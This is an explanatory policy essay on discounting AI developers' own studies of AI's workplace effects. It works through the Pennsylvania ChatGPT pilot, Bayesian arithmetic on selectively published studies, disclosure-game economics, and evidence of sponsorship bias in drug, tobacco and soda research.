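# How policymakers should weigh evidence on AI's effects that comes from AI developers

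## What developer evidence is and why policymakers depend on it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish much of the research on how those systems affect jobs, productivity and safety. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes its rival Claude, each have a team of economists who study how people use their company's system at work. Legislators and regulators rely on such research because outsiders often cannot produce anything like it, even though the companies sell the products they study.

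In a pilot between March 2024 and March 2025, Pennsylvania gave 175 employees in 14 agencies access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of the chatbot. In May 2025 an official described the results to a state House committee, whose chair expected the pilot's insights to be "of great help" in its work on AI, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *House Communications & Technology Committee discusses Pennsylvania's AI Pilot Program*. One of the state's main findings was that users saved 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of an eight-hour workday. A legislator who took that number at face value could reasonably vote to buy licences for the whole workforce, or question how many clerks the state still needs.

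The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) is open about the source of the figure of 95 minutes saved per day, which is an average of estimates that participants gave in an exit survey. The participants were volunteers, OpenAI led some of their training, and only 136 of the 175 gave direct feedback. State officials warn that the group did not represent the state's workforce and that people who gave up on ChatGPT may have ignored the surveys. Respondents also estimated that they used the tool for an average of 35 minutes a day. If both averages are right, they did 130 minutes' worth of work in 35 minutes, which is believable for some drafting tasks but harder to believe of an average day. The report describes surveys, focus groups and interviews, but no comparable group of employees working without the tool.

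OpenAI left these qualifications out. OpenAI (2025) put the pilot's saving at about 105 minutes a day when it announced its government business in June 2025. In August it offered ChatGPT to every federal agency for $1 for a year. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) gave the figure as 95 minutes "saved" and did not mention that employees had estimated it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still printed the 95-minute figure a year later, but attributed it to participants' own reports.

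The pilot is decent evidence that willing, trained employees liked ChatGPT and believed it saved them a lot of time, but weak evidence of how many hours a state would gain by buying it for everyone.

### Degrees of independence

Developer evidence means a study, dataset or test result about an AI system's effects that the company building the system produced, paid for or made possible. The definition is wide because a company can influence research through data and access as well as money. All such evidence comes with a conflict of interest because someone reporting the result stands to gain or lose from what it shows, even if that doesn't change what they report.

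Studies of AI's effects vary in how independent they are of the developer. In an in-house study, the company's own staff choose the question, hold the data and decide whether to publish. Adding a partner does not necessarily make the study independent. OpenAI's partner for *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study of freelance work, was Upwork, a freelance marketplace with its own stake in the answer. In a paid outside study, a consultancy or university does the work under contract, and its independence depends largely on whether the contract lets the developer see results early, ask for changes or refuse publication.

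Academic studies that use company data are harder to classify, since the researchers may take no money from the company. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook, on the 2020 US election. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the outside observer who oversaw the project called the arrangement "independence by permission". In an earlier Meta data-sharing programme, researchers produced several papers before it emerged that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Meta intended the error, but the researchers had no other data to check the dataset against.

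Independent studies draw on public data or collect their own. Monroe (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describes a nationally representative survey of workers' AI use, with funding from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation. The Yale Budget Lab, a university policy group, found no clear effect of AI on employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Official statistics are the most independent of developers, since they come from government agencies that have no AI product to sell.

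Government pilots fall between developer evidence and independent evidence. Pennsylvania's officials wrote their own report, with advice from Carnegie Mellon University, but they ran the pilot with OpenAI. The administration had also announced the programme as "first-in-the-nation", so it had its own reasons to want the pilot to succeed. Independent evidence isn't always better, since a legislator can learn more from a careful in-house experiment than from an independent survey with a vague question.

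### What developers have that others lack

AI developers' most obvious advantage is that they hold the records of users' conversations with their models. In October 2026 OpenAI released data on 165 kinds of work activity across nearly 100 countries (*ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026), which no university could have compiled without the company's logs. Anthropic publishes a comparable series, the Anthropic Economic Index, and reports that policymakers have found it useful (Anthropic, 2026). Developer data is also attractive because it is available quickly. Employment rates, wages and layoffs track what has already happened, "often with meaningful delay", as Anthropic (2026) put it when launching a monthly survey to supplement them.

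Developers also control access to their unreleased models, so a legislature that wants to know what next year's system can do, or how it might fail, has to ask the company building it or someone that company has given access. And a developer can experiment on its own product, giving a feature to some users and withholding it from others, at a scale no outside laboratory can match.

Differences in money and staff widen the gap. Equitable Growth's *Accelerating research can help fill the AI knowledge gaps for U.S. policymakers* argues that only the largest firms can afford the most powerful research, that public institutions struggle to compete with them for talent, and that policymakers should not have to depend solely on evidence from companies selling the technology. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that, unusually for a global problem, the industry that might face regulation generates and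 controls the data that would justify regulation.

Governments have meanwhile let their own capacity to assess technology shrink. Congress closed its in-house technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding it. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2026, the chair, Jim Banks, complained that labour statistics too often fail to show how AI is changing the tasks within occupations (*Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts*, Roll Call, 2026). Cities are in an even weaker position. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that at a New York council hearing in October 2026, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta assured members that the companies were focused on safety, while former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind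 described a reckless culture. Both groups had inside knowledge, and a city council has few means of checking either account.

One proposed remedy would still let developers decide what they disclose. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced that April, would let AI companies send the Labor Department summary data on how people use their systems. Participation would be voluntary, and no federal agency could draw an adverse inference from a refusal. The department would publish the data without saying which company supplied it, so readers could not take that company's interests into account. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026).

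### Experiments, effect sizes and confidence intervals

The power to experiment matters because an experiment can avoid the main weakness of the Pennsylvania figure. A randomised experiment assigns people or tasks by chance to work with or without the AI tool, so apart from luck, the groups differ only in whether they have the tool. Enthusiasts and sceptics are spread roughly evenly between the groups, so a difference in results is evidence of the tool's effect.

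Suppose a state gives an AI tool to 100 of 200 caseworkers, chosen at random, and times everyone on the same kind of file. Those with the tool average 50 minutes and the others 60. The effect size is the difference between those averages, which is 10 minutes, or 17%. Researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary, so that they can compare studies that measured outcomes on different scales. If the standard deviation here is 20 minutes, the standardised effect is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5.

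Drawing lots again would have produced a slightly different estimate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. If the study were repeated many times, about 95 of every 100 of the usual 95% intervals would contain the true effect. For the caseworkers, the interval runs from about 4.5 to 15.5 minutes saved. With the same averages but only 25 people in each group, it would run from about −1 to 21, so the state could not rule out that the tool slowed people down slightly.

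Researchers call a result statistically significant when a difference at least as large as the one observed would be unlikely if the tool had no effect, usually meaning a probability, or p-value, below 0.05. A significant effect can still be too small to matter. With a million users, a developer could show with near certainty that a feature saves four seconds. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it doesn't get wider if all the participants were volunteers or if the company ran six studies and released only the best one.

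### Five places where interest can enter

A stake in the result can affect a study's question, design and analysis, whether it is published, and how it is promoted. None of this requires fraud, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that the methods of influence they describe do not typically involve it.

Developers shape their evidence first by choosing which questions to study. Anthropic analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude to learn how scientists use it, why some tasks attract more use and how AI could speed up discovery. Those are sensible questions, but a researcher with no product to sell might have started by asking how often Claude misled scientists.

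Designing a study includes choosing the participants and what to measure. Trained volunteers, like Pennsylvania's, will probably report larger time savings than a whole workforce would. The choice of outcome can matter even more, because a study that measures only time saved can report a success without showing that productivity improved. Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. It gave about 30% of its 1,000 licences to randomly selected staff and the rest to volunteers. Most users saved time, but the evaluators found no evidence that the savings had improved productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025).

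Analysing data leaves room for judgement. Pennsylvania's figure of 95 minutes saved is an average over people who answered the exit survey. If all 136 participants who gave feedback answered it, and the other 39 saved no time, the average for the whole group would be 74 minutes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from social media, where Meta's researchers accepted a lenient threshold, p below 0.1, when looking for benefits to users' well-being. In the 2020 election collaboration, which looked at possible harms, the researchers applied a stricter correction for having tested many outcomes at once. They estimated that leaving the platform cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. The correction raised the p-value to 0.076, so they judged the effect not significant, although it would have passed the threshold used for benefits. Correcting for many tests is good practice,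 but it is a problem to do so for harms and not for benefits.

Developers decide which of their results to publish. OpenAI chose which tabulations of ChatGPT use to release in October 2026, and outsiders cannot know what else its economists tabulated. Choosing which results to publish based on their content is selective reporting. Some Meta staff have accused their company of going further and hiding research on risks to children.

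Cautious findings can lose their caveats when companies promote them. After a British government trial in which Copilot users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, Microsoft multiplied the figure into nearly two weeks per person per year. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reported that users saved 19 minutes in another department's trial of the same product. Carahsoft, a software reseller, labels the Pennsylvania officials' work an "OpenAI Report" on its download page, *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT*. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer warned that the participants in its own ChatGPT pilot were not a representative sample. When the department published the pilot, OpenAI's head of global affairs still called it "a clear signal" that AI helps public servants, according to ABC11's *AI study by state, NCCU reveals most found Chat GPT helpful*.

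A legislator who looks only for invented data will miss small choices that are each defensible but can together produce sponsorship bias, the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them more than comparable independent studies do. Researchers have measured this bias in medicine and other fields.

### Which results a developer gains from

An AI developer's interests are harder to identify than those of a tobacco company, for which a finding of harm was bad news. An estimate that AI can do half the tasks in an occupation appeals to employers who want a smaller payroll and to investors who value the developer by the wages its product might replace, but it also gives senators a reason to regulate. According to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025), two senators who proposed making major companies report AI-related layoffs and hiring cited a warning from Anthropic's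 chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, models three paths to 2030. On the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. On the most extreme, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Investors could cite the extreme path for its growth, and trade unions could cite it for its unemployment.

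Evidence of danger is just as ambiguous, because it can hurt or help the developer. It may scare away customers or delay a release. But it also advertises a powerful product, and it may justify safety rules whose fixed costs are harder for small rivals to bear than for a company that already has testing staff. Izaguirre notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said their advanced products need regulation. Sincere concern and commercial interest explain that position equally well, so it reveals little about the companies' motives.

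| Claim | Who may gain | What it may cost the developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves workers time | The developer, through sales; officials who bought the tool | Little, unless buyers later measure output |
| AI can do much of an occupation's work | The developer, with employers and investors; campaigners for labour protections | Public hostility, new taxes or reporting duties |
| AI has had little effect on employment so far | Developers and employers who want to avoid regulation | Investors' doubts about demand |
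| A new model has dangerous abilities | Campaigners for safety rules; developers that can afford to comply | Lost sales, a delayed release, stricter rules |
| A model passed its safety tests | The developer and its customers | Embarrassment or liability if the model later does harm |

The audience is often a better guide to a developer's interest than the topic. OpenAI offered federal agencies a tool that it said saved employees 95 minutes a day. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which the company presents as "a better map for policy", sorts 921 occupations covering 148 million US jobs and emphasises that AI can take over many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation. Both claims may be true, but an agency deciding whether to buy the tool and a committee worried about layoffs each need to see the two together.

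## How far a reader should discount a result its publisher chose to release

How far to discount a result that a developer gains from depends mostly on how many studies the developer ran and which of them it would have published. A reader can estimate the effect of both with simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of a favourable study

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI tool has a real benefit. This is the legislator's prior. The developer then publishes a favourable study. Studies of this design come out favourable 80% of the time if the benefit is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, so a favourable result is four times as likely if the benefit is real (a likelihood ratio of 4). Out of 100 such tools, 50 would have the benefit, and 40 of those would get a favourable study. Of the 50 without it, 10 would get a favourable study by chance. Of the 50 tools with favourable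 studies, 40 have the benefit, so the legislator's belief should rise to 80%.

If the developer ran three such studies and publishes only a favourable one, the result is much weaker evidence. The chance of at least one favourable result in three attempts is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992, if the benefit is real, and 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488, if it isn't. The likelihood ratio drops to about 2, and the legislator's belief that the benefit is real rises only to 67%. With ten attempts, even a useless tool has an 89% chance of producing a favourable study, and belief rises only to 53%. If the developer ran three studies and publishes none, the legislator can infer that all three failed. The probability of that is 0.008 if the benefit is real and 0.512 if it isn't, so belief should fall below 2%.

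These figures assume that the developer would publish only one favourable result however many it had, or that it stopped running studies after its first success. If it would have published every success, a single favourable study out of three means the other two failed, and belief should fall to 20%.

If the developer ran exactly one study, a favourable result deserves its full weight, even if the legislator is sure the developer would have buried a bad one. The favourable result had a probability of 0.8 if the benefit is real and 0.2 if it isn't, whatever the developer would have done with a failure, so the ratio is still 4 and the legislator's estimate still rises to 80%. The developer's willingness to bury failures matters only when no result appears. In that case, a legislator who knows that the study finished should lower the estimate to 20%.

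A single study is weaker evidence if its design favours the tool. With hand-picked volunteers and a lenient measure of success, the chance of a favourable result might be 0.95 if the benefit is real and 0.6 if it isn't. The ratio of those chances is about 1.6, so the result raises a reader's belief from 50% to only 61%. Readers can often spot a lenient design in the published methods, but they can't detect unreported attempts from the paper.

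Facebook employees published a study in which hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell whether this was the company's first attempt or the first one that worked. They suspect that earlier attempts had failed, partly because they know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed. A company that can run hundreds of experiments has more room to hide failures than a university team that can afford only one, so readers should give the same published result less weight when it comes from the company. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes a similar theoretical result by Rappoport (2025), in which readers respond less favourably to a sender they expect to hold more information.

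Readers can also go wrong by combining the published studies and ignoring the unpublished ones. Suppose ten teams each study a useless tool once. On average, two will get a favourable result by luck. If only those two publish, a reader who starts at even odds and takes both results at face value multiplies their likelihood ratios, 4 and 4, to get 16 and becomes 94% sure that the tool works. Including the eight unfavourable results, each with a ratio of a quarter, would lower that to about 0.02%.

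Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated policymakers in roughly this position. Scientists in the model test a new treatment that works slightly more often than the old one. The policymakers hear from some of the scientists, and also from a propagandist who passes on only results that happen to favour the old treatment. Every result is genuine. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that the old one was.

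When the propagandist ran its own studies, it did best by splitting its budget into the smallest studies possible. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and the old one 50%, the new one will look worse in about a quarter of studies with ten patients, but in fewer than one in a thousand studies with 1,000 patients. Larger studies therefore give a publisher fewer misleading results to choose from. The simulated policymakers took each result at face value. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that real ones could protect themselves by consulting more scientists and allowing for the possibility that someone has filtered the evidence.

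### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied the same problem in markets, where sellers choose what to tell buyers. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart favours one model on lifetime cost. A sensible customer wonders about the charts the salesman chose not to show.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that this kind of suspicion can force sellers to disclose nearly everything. Suppose developers have each measured how many minutes a day their tool saves, that any figure from 0 to 60 is equally likely, and that they can prove their figures. If readers assumed that silent developers had average results, 30 minutes, every developer with a better figure would publish. The silent ones would then average 15 minutes, so those above 15 would publish too, and so on until only developers whose tools saved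 no time stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), it requires that disclosure cost nothing and that readers know the developer has the information.

AI developers often fail to meet the second condition, because readers do not know what studies they have done. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer ran one study or none. The probability that it stays silent is then 0.6 if the benefit is real and 0.9 if it isn't, so silence lowers a reader's belief in the benefit only from 50% to 40%. Publishing a failed study would lower it to 20%, so a developer with a failed study does better by staying silent. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) also finds, across several models, that unravelling fails when readers don't know how much evidence the sender holds and the sender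 cannot prove that it has no more.

A developer may also have an innocent reason for silence, since publishing usage data might expose customers' secrets or help a competitor. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that such harm prevents unravelling only if it outweighs what the sender would gain by disclosing. Confidentiality is therefore a weaker excuse for withholding a one-line average than for declining to release users' conversations.

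Unravelling can also fail because officials often face a yes-or-no choice, a problem *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses. In the example of minutes saved, suppose an agency will buy the tool if it expects savings of at least 20 minutes. Before any developer publishes, the agency expects 30, so it buys. Developers with excellent results therefore don't need to prove them, and a developer whose tool saves five minutes makes the sale by withholding its result. An agency can remove that advantage by refusing to buy without evidence.

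The theory also assumes sceptical readers, and laboratory evidence suggests that many people aren't sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Legislators seldom get such feedback, since they may wait years to learn whether a tool worked.

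### Chosen samples and results against interest

When a publisher chooses which result to release, a good result is less convincing and a bad one is more convincing. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, model a researcher who tries a treatment on one person in Milan and one in Copenhagen, then reports only the better outcome. In each city the treatment works for everyone or for no one, with equal probability, and half of all people would do well without it. An evaluator wants to know the treatment's average effect across the two cities, on a scale from 0 to 1.

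If the researcher had picked a city at random, the best possible outcome would support an estimate of 3/4 and the worst an estimate of 1/4. When the evaluator knows that the researcher reports the better of two outcomes, the best outcome supports a slightly lower estimate of 5/7, and the worst supports an estimate of 0 because the researcher would have reported anything better.

Selection can also happen before a study begins, when researchers choose where to run it. Di Tillio and colleagues cite an analysis by Allcott (2015) of 111 randomised experiments on saving energy, which a company ran with local utilities across the United States. Results from the first ten sites substantially overstated the average effect at the next 101, although each experiment was randomised and the whole set covered more than eight million people. An AI developer that tries its tool first with its keenest customers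 could mislead readers in the same way.

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested a simplified version of the model in a laboratory. Participants playing researchers learned whether a treatment worked at one of two sites, then chose where to run the trial. Because they could choose the site, a good result should have supported an estimate of 2/3 rather than 3/4. In theory, the evaluators' caution should sometimes have left researchers worse off than if they had known nothing. The researchers chose sites much as the theory predicted, but the evaluators did not behave as predicted, and the researchers gained from manipulation at every level of scepticism tested.

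*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that the highest of several measurements can be a better guide than one taken at random, provided that the errors follow a bell curve and the reader knows how many measurements there were. The highest of ten varies less from one set to another than a single measurement does, and a reader who knows there were ten can correct for the selection. Readers who don't know the number tend to do worse, which is one more reason to ask developers how many studies they ran.

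By the same reasoning, a result against interest, meaning a finding that appears to harm its publisher, deserves extra weight if the study was designed to flatter the product. In the earlier example of a flattering design, an unfavourable result had a probability of 0.05 if the benefit was real and 0.4 if it wasn't. Belief that the benefit is real should fall to 11%, compared with 20% after a failure in a fair study, because the tool failed a test that its maker had made easy. If a developer runs one fair study and has bound itself to publish the result either way, an unfavourable result deserves the same weight as it would coming from a university.

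Readers can easily misjudge a developer's interest, especially when the developer warns that its own model is dangerous. If the warning would only drive away customers, the developer might publish it with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. Because publication is ten times as likely if the danger is real, the warning would raise a reader's belief in the danger from 50% to 91%. If the warning would also help the developer against smaller rivals, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.6, and the reader's belief would rise only to 60%. A reader should therefore ask how likely the developer would have been to publish the warning if it were false, rather than how uncomfortable the warning sounds.

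Readers should be similarly careful when a mostly favourable report includes a little bad news. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Gao, 2025) describes a model in which senders sometimes disclose bad results so that their evidence resembles that of a sender with a better product. A developer that admits a few minor faults may be candid, or may be admitting them because a report without any would look suspicious.

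### How funding honest researchers can skew a field

Selection can distort a whole field even when every researcher publishes every result. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case involving drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard measured whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and tended to give more favourable results.

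Drug companies funded researchers who shared Morganroth's approach. When Winkle began to find potentially deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers they continued to fund published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, until even scientists without industry funding used their method. In 1989 a randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, they had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before any company paid him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the harm.

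Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection and show in a simulation that it can happen without dishonesty. Twenty researchers compare a harmful drug with no treatment, and some use methods that happen to make the drug look better than it is. A company pays those researchers to run more trials. Their results then influence colleagues more, and newcomers are more likely to learn their methods. The more money the company spent, the less often the community reached the right answer. When everyone used the same method, the company could not select among them and the effect disappeared.

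Independent funding made matters worse when it went to the most productive researchers, because company money had helped make them productive. The independent funding helped once the funder ignored company-funded work when judging applicants.

An AI developer could have the same effect by giving data, access or credits to economists who measure time saved, while declining to work with those who measure errors or the quality of finished work. Discounting company-funded papers would not fully correct for this, because researchers who take no money can also adopt the favoured method. A legislator can learn more by asking whether the conclusion still holds when someone measures the outcome differently, as Britain's Department for Business and Trade did with Copilot.

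### When a discount changes the decision

A discount matters only if it lowers the probability a reader assigns to a claim below the point at which acting on it makes sense. If acting on a false claim would cause a loss of W and ignoring a true one would cause a loss of F, that point is W ÷ (W + F).

Suppose a state is considering a small pilot of the AI tool. A useless pilot would waste $1 million, and missing a real benefit would cost $4 million, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The state is also considering a long contract for its whole workforce, with corresponding staff cuts. Signing the contract would cost $30 million if the tool doesn't work, and waiting would cost $10 million if it does, so the threshold is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%.

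| What the state knows | Belief that the tool works | Pilot (20%) | Contract (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 50% | Yes | No |
| One study run, favourable result | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Three studies run, one favourable result shown | 67% | Yes | No |
| One or three studies run (equally likely), one favourable result shown | 72% | Yes | No |
| Nothing published, even chance that a single study exists | 40% | Yes | No |
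| Three studies run, none shown | Under 2% | No | No |

Officials should go ahead with the pilot even without the favourable study, so they don't need to settle how far to discount it. The decision on the contract depends entirely on whether the published study was the only one. A 50% chance that the developer ran two others and didn't publish them is enough to rule the contract out, so the state should find out before signing how many studies the developer ran.

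The same reasoning applies to warnings. A legislature that would require a minor precaution if a danger were at least 20% likely can act on a developer's warning without settling the developer's motives, whether it puts the likelihood at 60% or 91%. The motives matter a great deal for a burdensome ban with a threshold of 75%, because the two estimates lead to different decisions.

### The case against discounting everything

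Developers will respond to how readers treat their studies. Suppose every official marks every favourable developer study down to 67%, however careful it is. A careful single study then fails to win the contract, just as the best of three studies does. The developer has no reason to pay for the careful study, and officials may lose evidence that nobody else could have produced.

Economic models give this objection some support. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, studies a seller who discloses information to steer buyers towards more profitable products. If buyers learn which products are more profitable, the seller can no longer steer them and may disclose less, which can leave them worse off. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, an evaluator who could forbid selective reporting sometimes does better by allowing it, because researchers who can choose what to report have a reason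 to collect more data.

Holman and Bruner report that some scholars want to give industry-funded research less weight, while critics object that this is unfair and that science should judge facts regardless of who reports them. Distrust can also go too far. Weatherall and colleagues note that some reasonable-sounding rules for discounting unreliable sources can split a community into camps that never agree.

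The best reply is to base the discount on what the developer could have hidden, and to reduce it when the developer proves that it hid nothing. If a developer registers a study in advance and can show that it ran no others, the result should get the full likelihood ratio of 4. Results from a developer that gives outside researchers an unconditional right to publish should be discounted less than results from one that keeps a veto. A bare promise to publish everything should reduce the discount very little, since a developer hiding failed studies can make the same promise.

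Developers have reason to want such safeguards. In the Milan and Copenhagen model, an evaluator might approve the treatment only if the estimated effect is at least 0.73. If the researcher tests one randomly chosen city, the best outcome supports an estimate of 0.75, and the researcher has a one in four chance of approval. If the researcher can secretly test both cities, the best outcome supports an estimate of only 0.71, and the evaluator never approves. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a credibility crisis. The evaluator loses useful evidence, and the researcher would be better off with a binding commitment to test only one city.

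## What studies of sponsored research found in medicine, tobacco and technology

Researchers have measured sponsorship bias most thoroughly in medicine, where companies often pay for trials of their own products and most published trials name their funder. They usually collect trials of similar treatments, sort them by who paid, and count how often the trials in each group favour the sponsor's product.

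### Drug and device trials

The best-known review of this kind is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017. Cochrane is an international organisation that pools the evidence on medical treatments. Lundh's team gathered 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

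Sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies did, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.17 to 1.37. At that risk ratio, if half of the other studies found the product effective, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. They found only four usable papers on harms, and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so a regulator can't determine from the review whether sponsored studies understate side effects.

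Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in whether researchers assigned patients by a truly random method, kept track of them all and reported every planned outcome. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often (a risk ratio of 0.83), so someone who reads only the conclusions runs a greater risk of being misled.

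Readers can't tell from the size of the gap alone how far to discount a sponsored result. In the earlier example, half of all tools work, and a fair study is favourable for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't, or 50% overall. If sponsored studies are favourable 1.27 times as often, their rate is 63.5%. If all the extra favourable results came from flattering studies of useless tools, a favourable sponsored study would justify only 63% confidence that a tool works, compared with 80% for a fair one. If companies instead ran equally fair studies but tested better products, 72.5% of the tested tools would work, and a favourable study would justify 91% confidence. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results, but they could not randomly assign sponsors to trials, so their count alone can't rule out the possibility that companies test better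 products.

Published figures can also make similar gaps look very different. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The reported odds ratio of 2.9 looks far larger than Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27, but it compares the odds of a favourable result, roughly 12 to 1 against 4 to 1. As a risk ratio, the gap is only 1.15.

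### The antidepressant trials that journals did not show

Counts of published trials leave out those that were never published. Erick Turner and colleagues avoided this problem in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) by using the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants approval for a drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA, so the files amount to a complete list. The researchers took the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

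The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive outcome. The FDA had therefore judged 37 (77%) of the 48 trials that looked positive in print to be positive. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA had judged 51% positive. The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files.

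Turner's team compared companies' published results with their complete results, not with those of independent researchers. The study therefore measures selective reporting, which is one way sponsorship bias can arise. It can't show who was responsible for each missing article, since journals may have rejected some of them.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* shows how several small distortions can add up, using 105 trials that include Turner's 74. The FDA had judged 52 of them negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published. Ten of the 25 were presented as positive, because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the trial's main outcome with a secondary one. Another five articles reported the negative result but described it favourably in the abstract. That left ten of the 52 trials with a published article that was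 plainly negative.

Reporting has since improved. In a follow-up study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. By then, governments and journals had begun to require trial registration. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. The standardised effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, so the published results still overstated it by about a fifth. The gap was half the earlier one.

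The average also hides large differences between drugs. Turner and colleagues list seven trials of vilazodone, two positive and five negative. Only the two positive ones appeared in journals, so even a careful reader without the FDA's list would have seen no negative trials.

### Reviews of passive smoking and sugary drinks

Funding can also affect how experts summarise existing research. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero investigated why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reached different conclusions. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between passive smoking and lung cancer. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues asked a similar question about sugary drinks and weight in 2013. Reviewers with funding from the soda industry were much more likely to report no clear link between sugar and obesity. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite both studies in their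 2025 paper on industry influence.

These comparisons help with the question that Cochrane's count left open. Two people reviewing the evidence on passive smoking can read largely the same studies, so a difference in their conclusions has to come from which studies they include, how they weigh them and how they word the result, rather than from one of them having tested a better product. The money may not have changed anyone's mind, though, because a company can look for reviewers who already agree with it, as drug companies did with heart researchers.

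Reviews of drug trials show a similar but less certain pattern. In *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, 40% of the company-supported reviews recommended the new drug without reservation, compared with 22% of the others. Chance could explain that difference in so small a sample. But an earlier study by the same researchers compared reviews closely matched by drug and disease, and found a statistically significant difference. Because the drugs were matched, companies' skill at choosing better drugs is unlikely to explain the result.

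AI policy depends heavily on summaries of this kind. A developer's white paper on AI and jobs, for example, may consist of a selection of other people's studies and an overall judgement of their findings, with no new data.

### Should reviewers mark a study down for its funder?

If the usual quality checks miss the bias, reviewers could mark a study down because a company paid for it. In 2013, two researchers debated in the Cochrane Library whether to add funding source as a standard item in Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. Cochrane's reviewers use this standard form to grade each trial as being at low, high or unclear risk of several kinds of fault.

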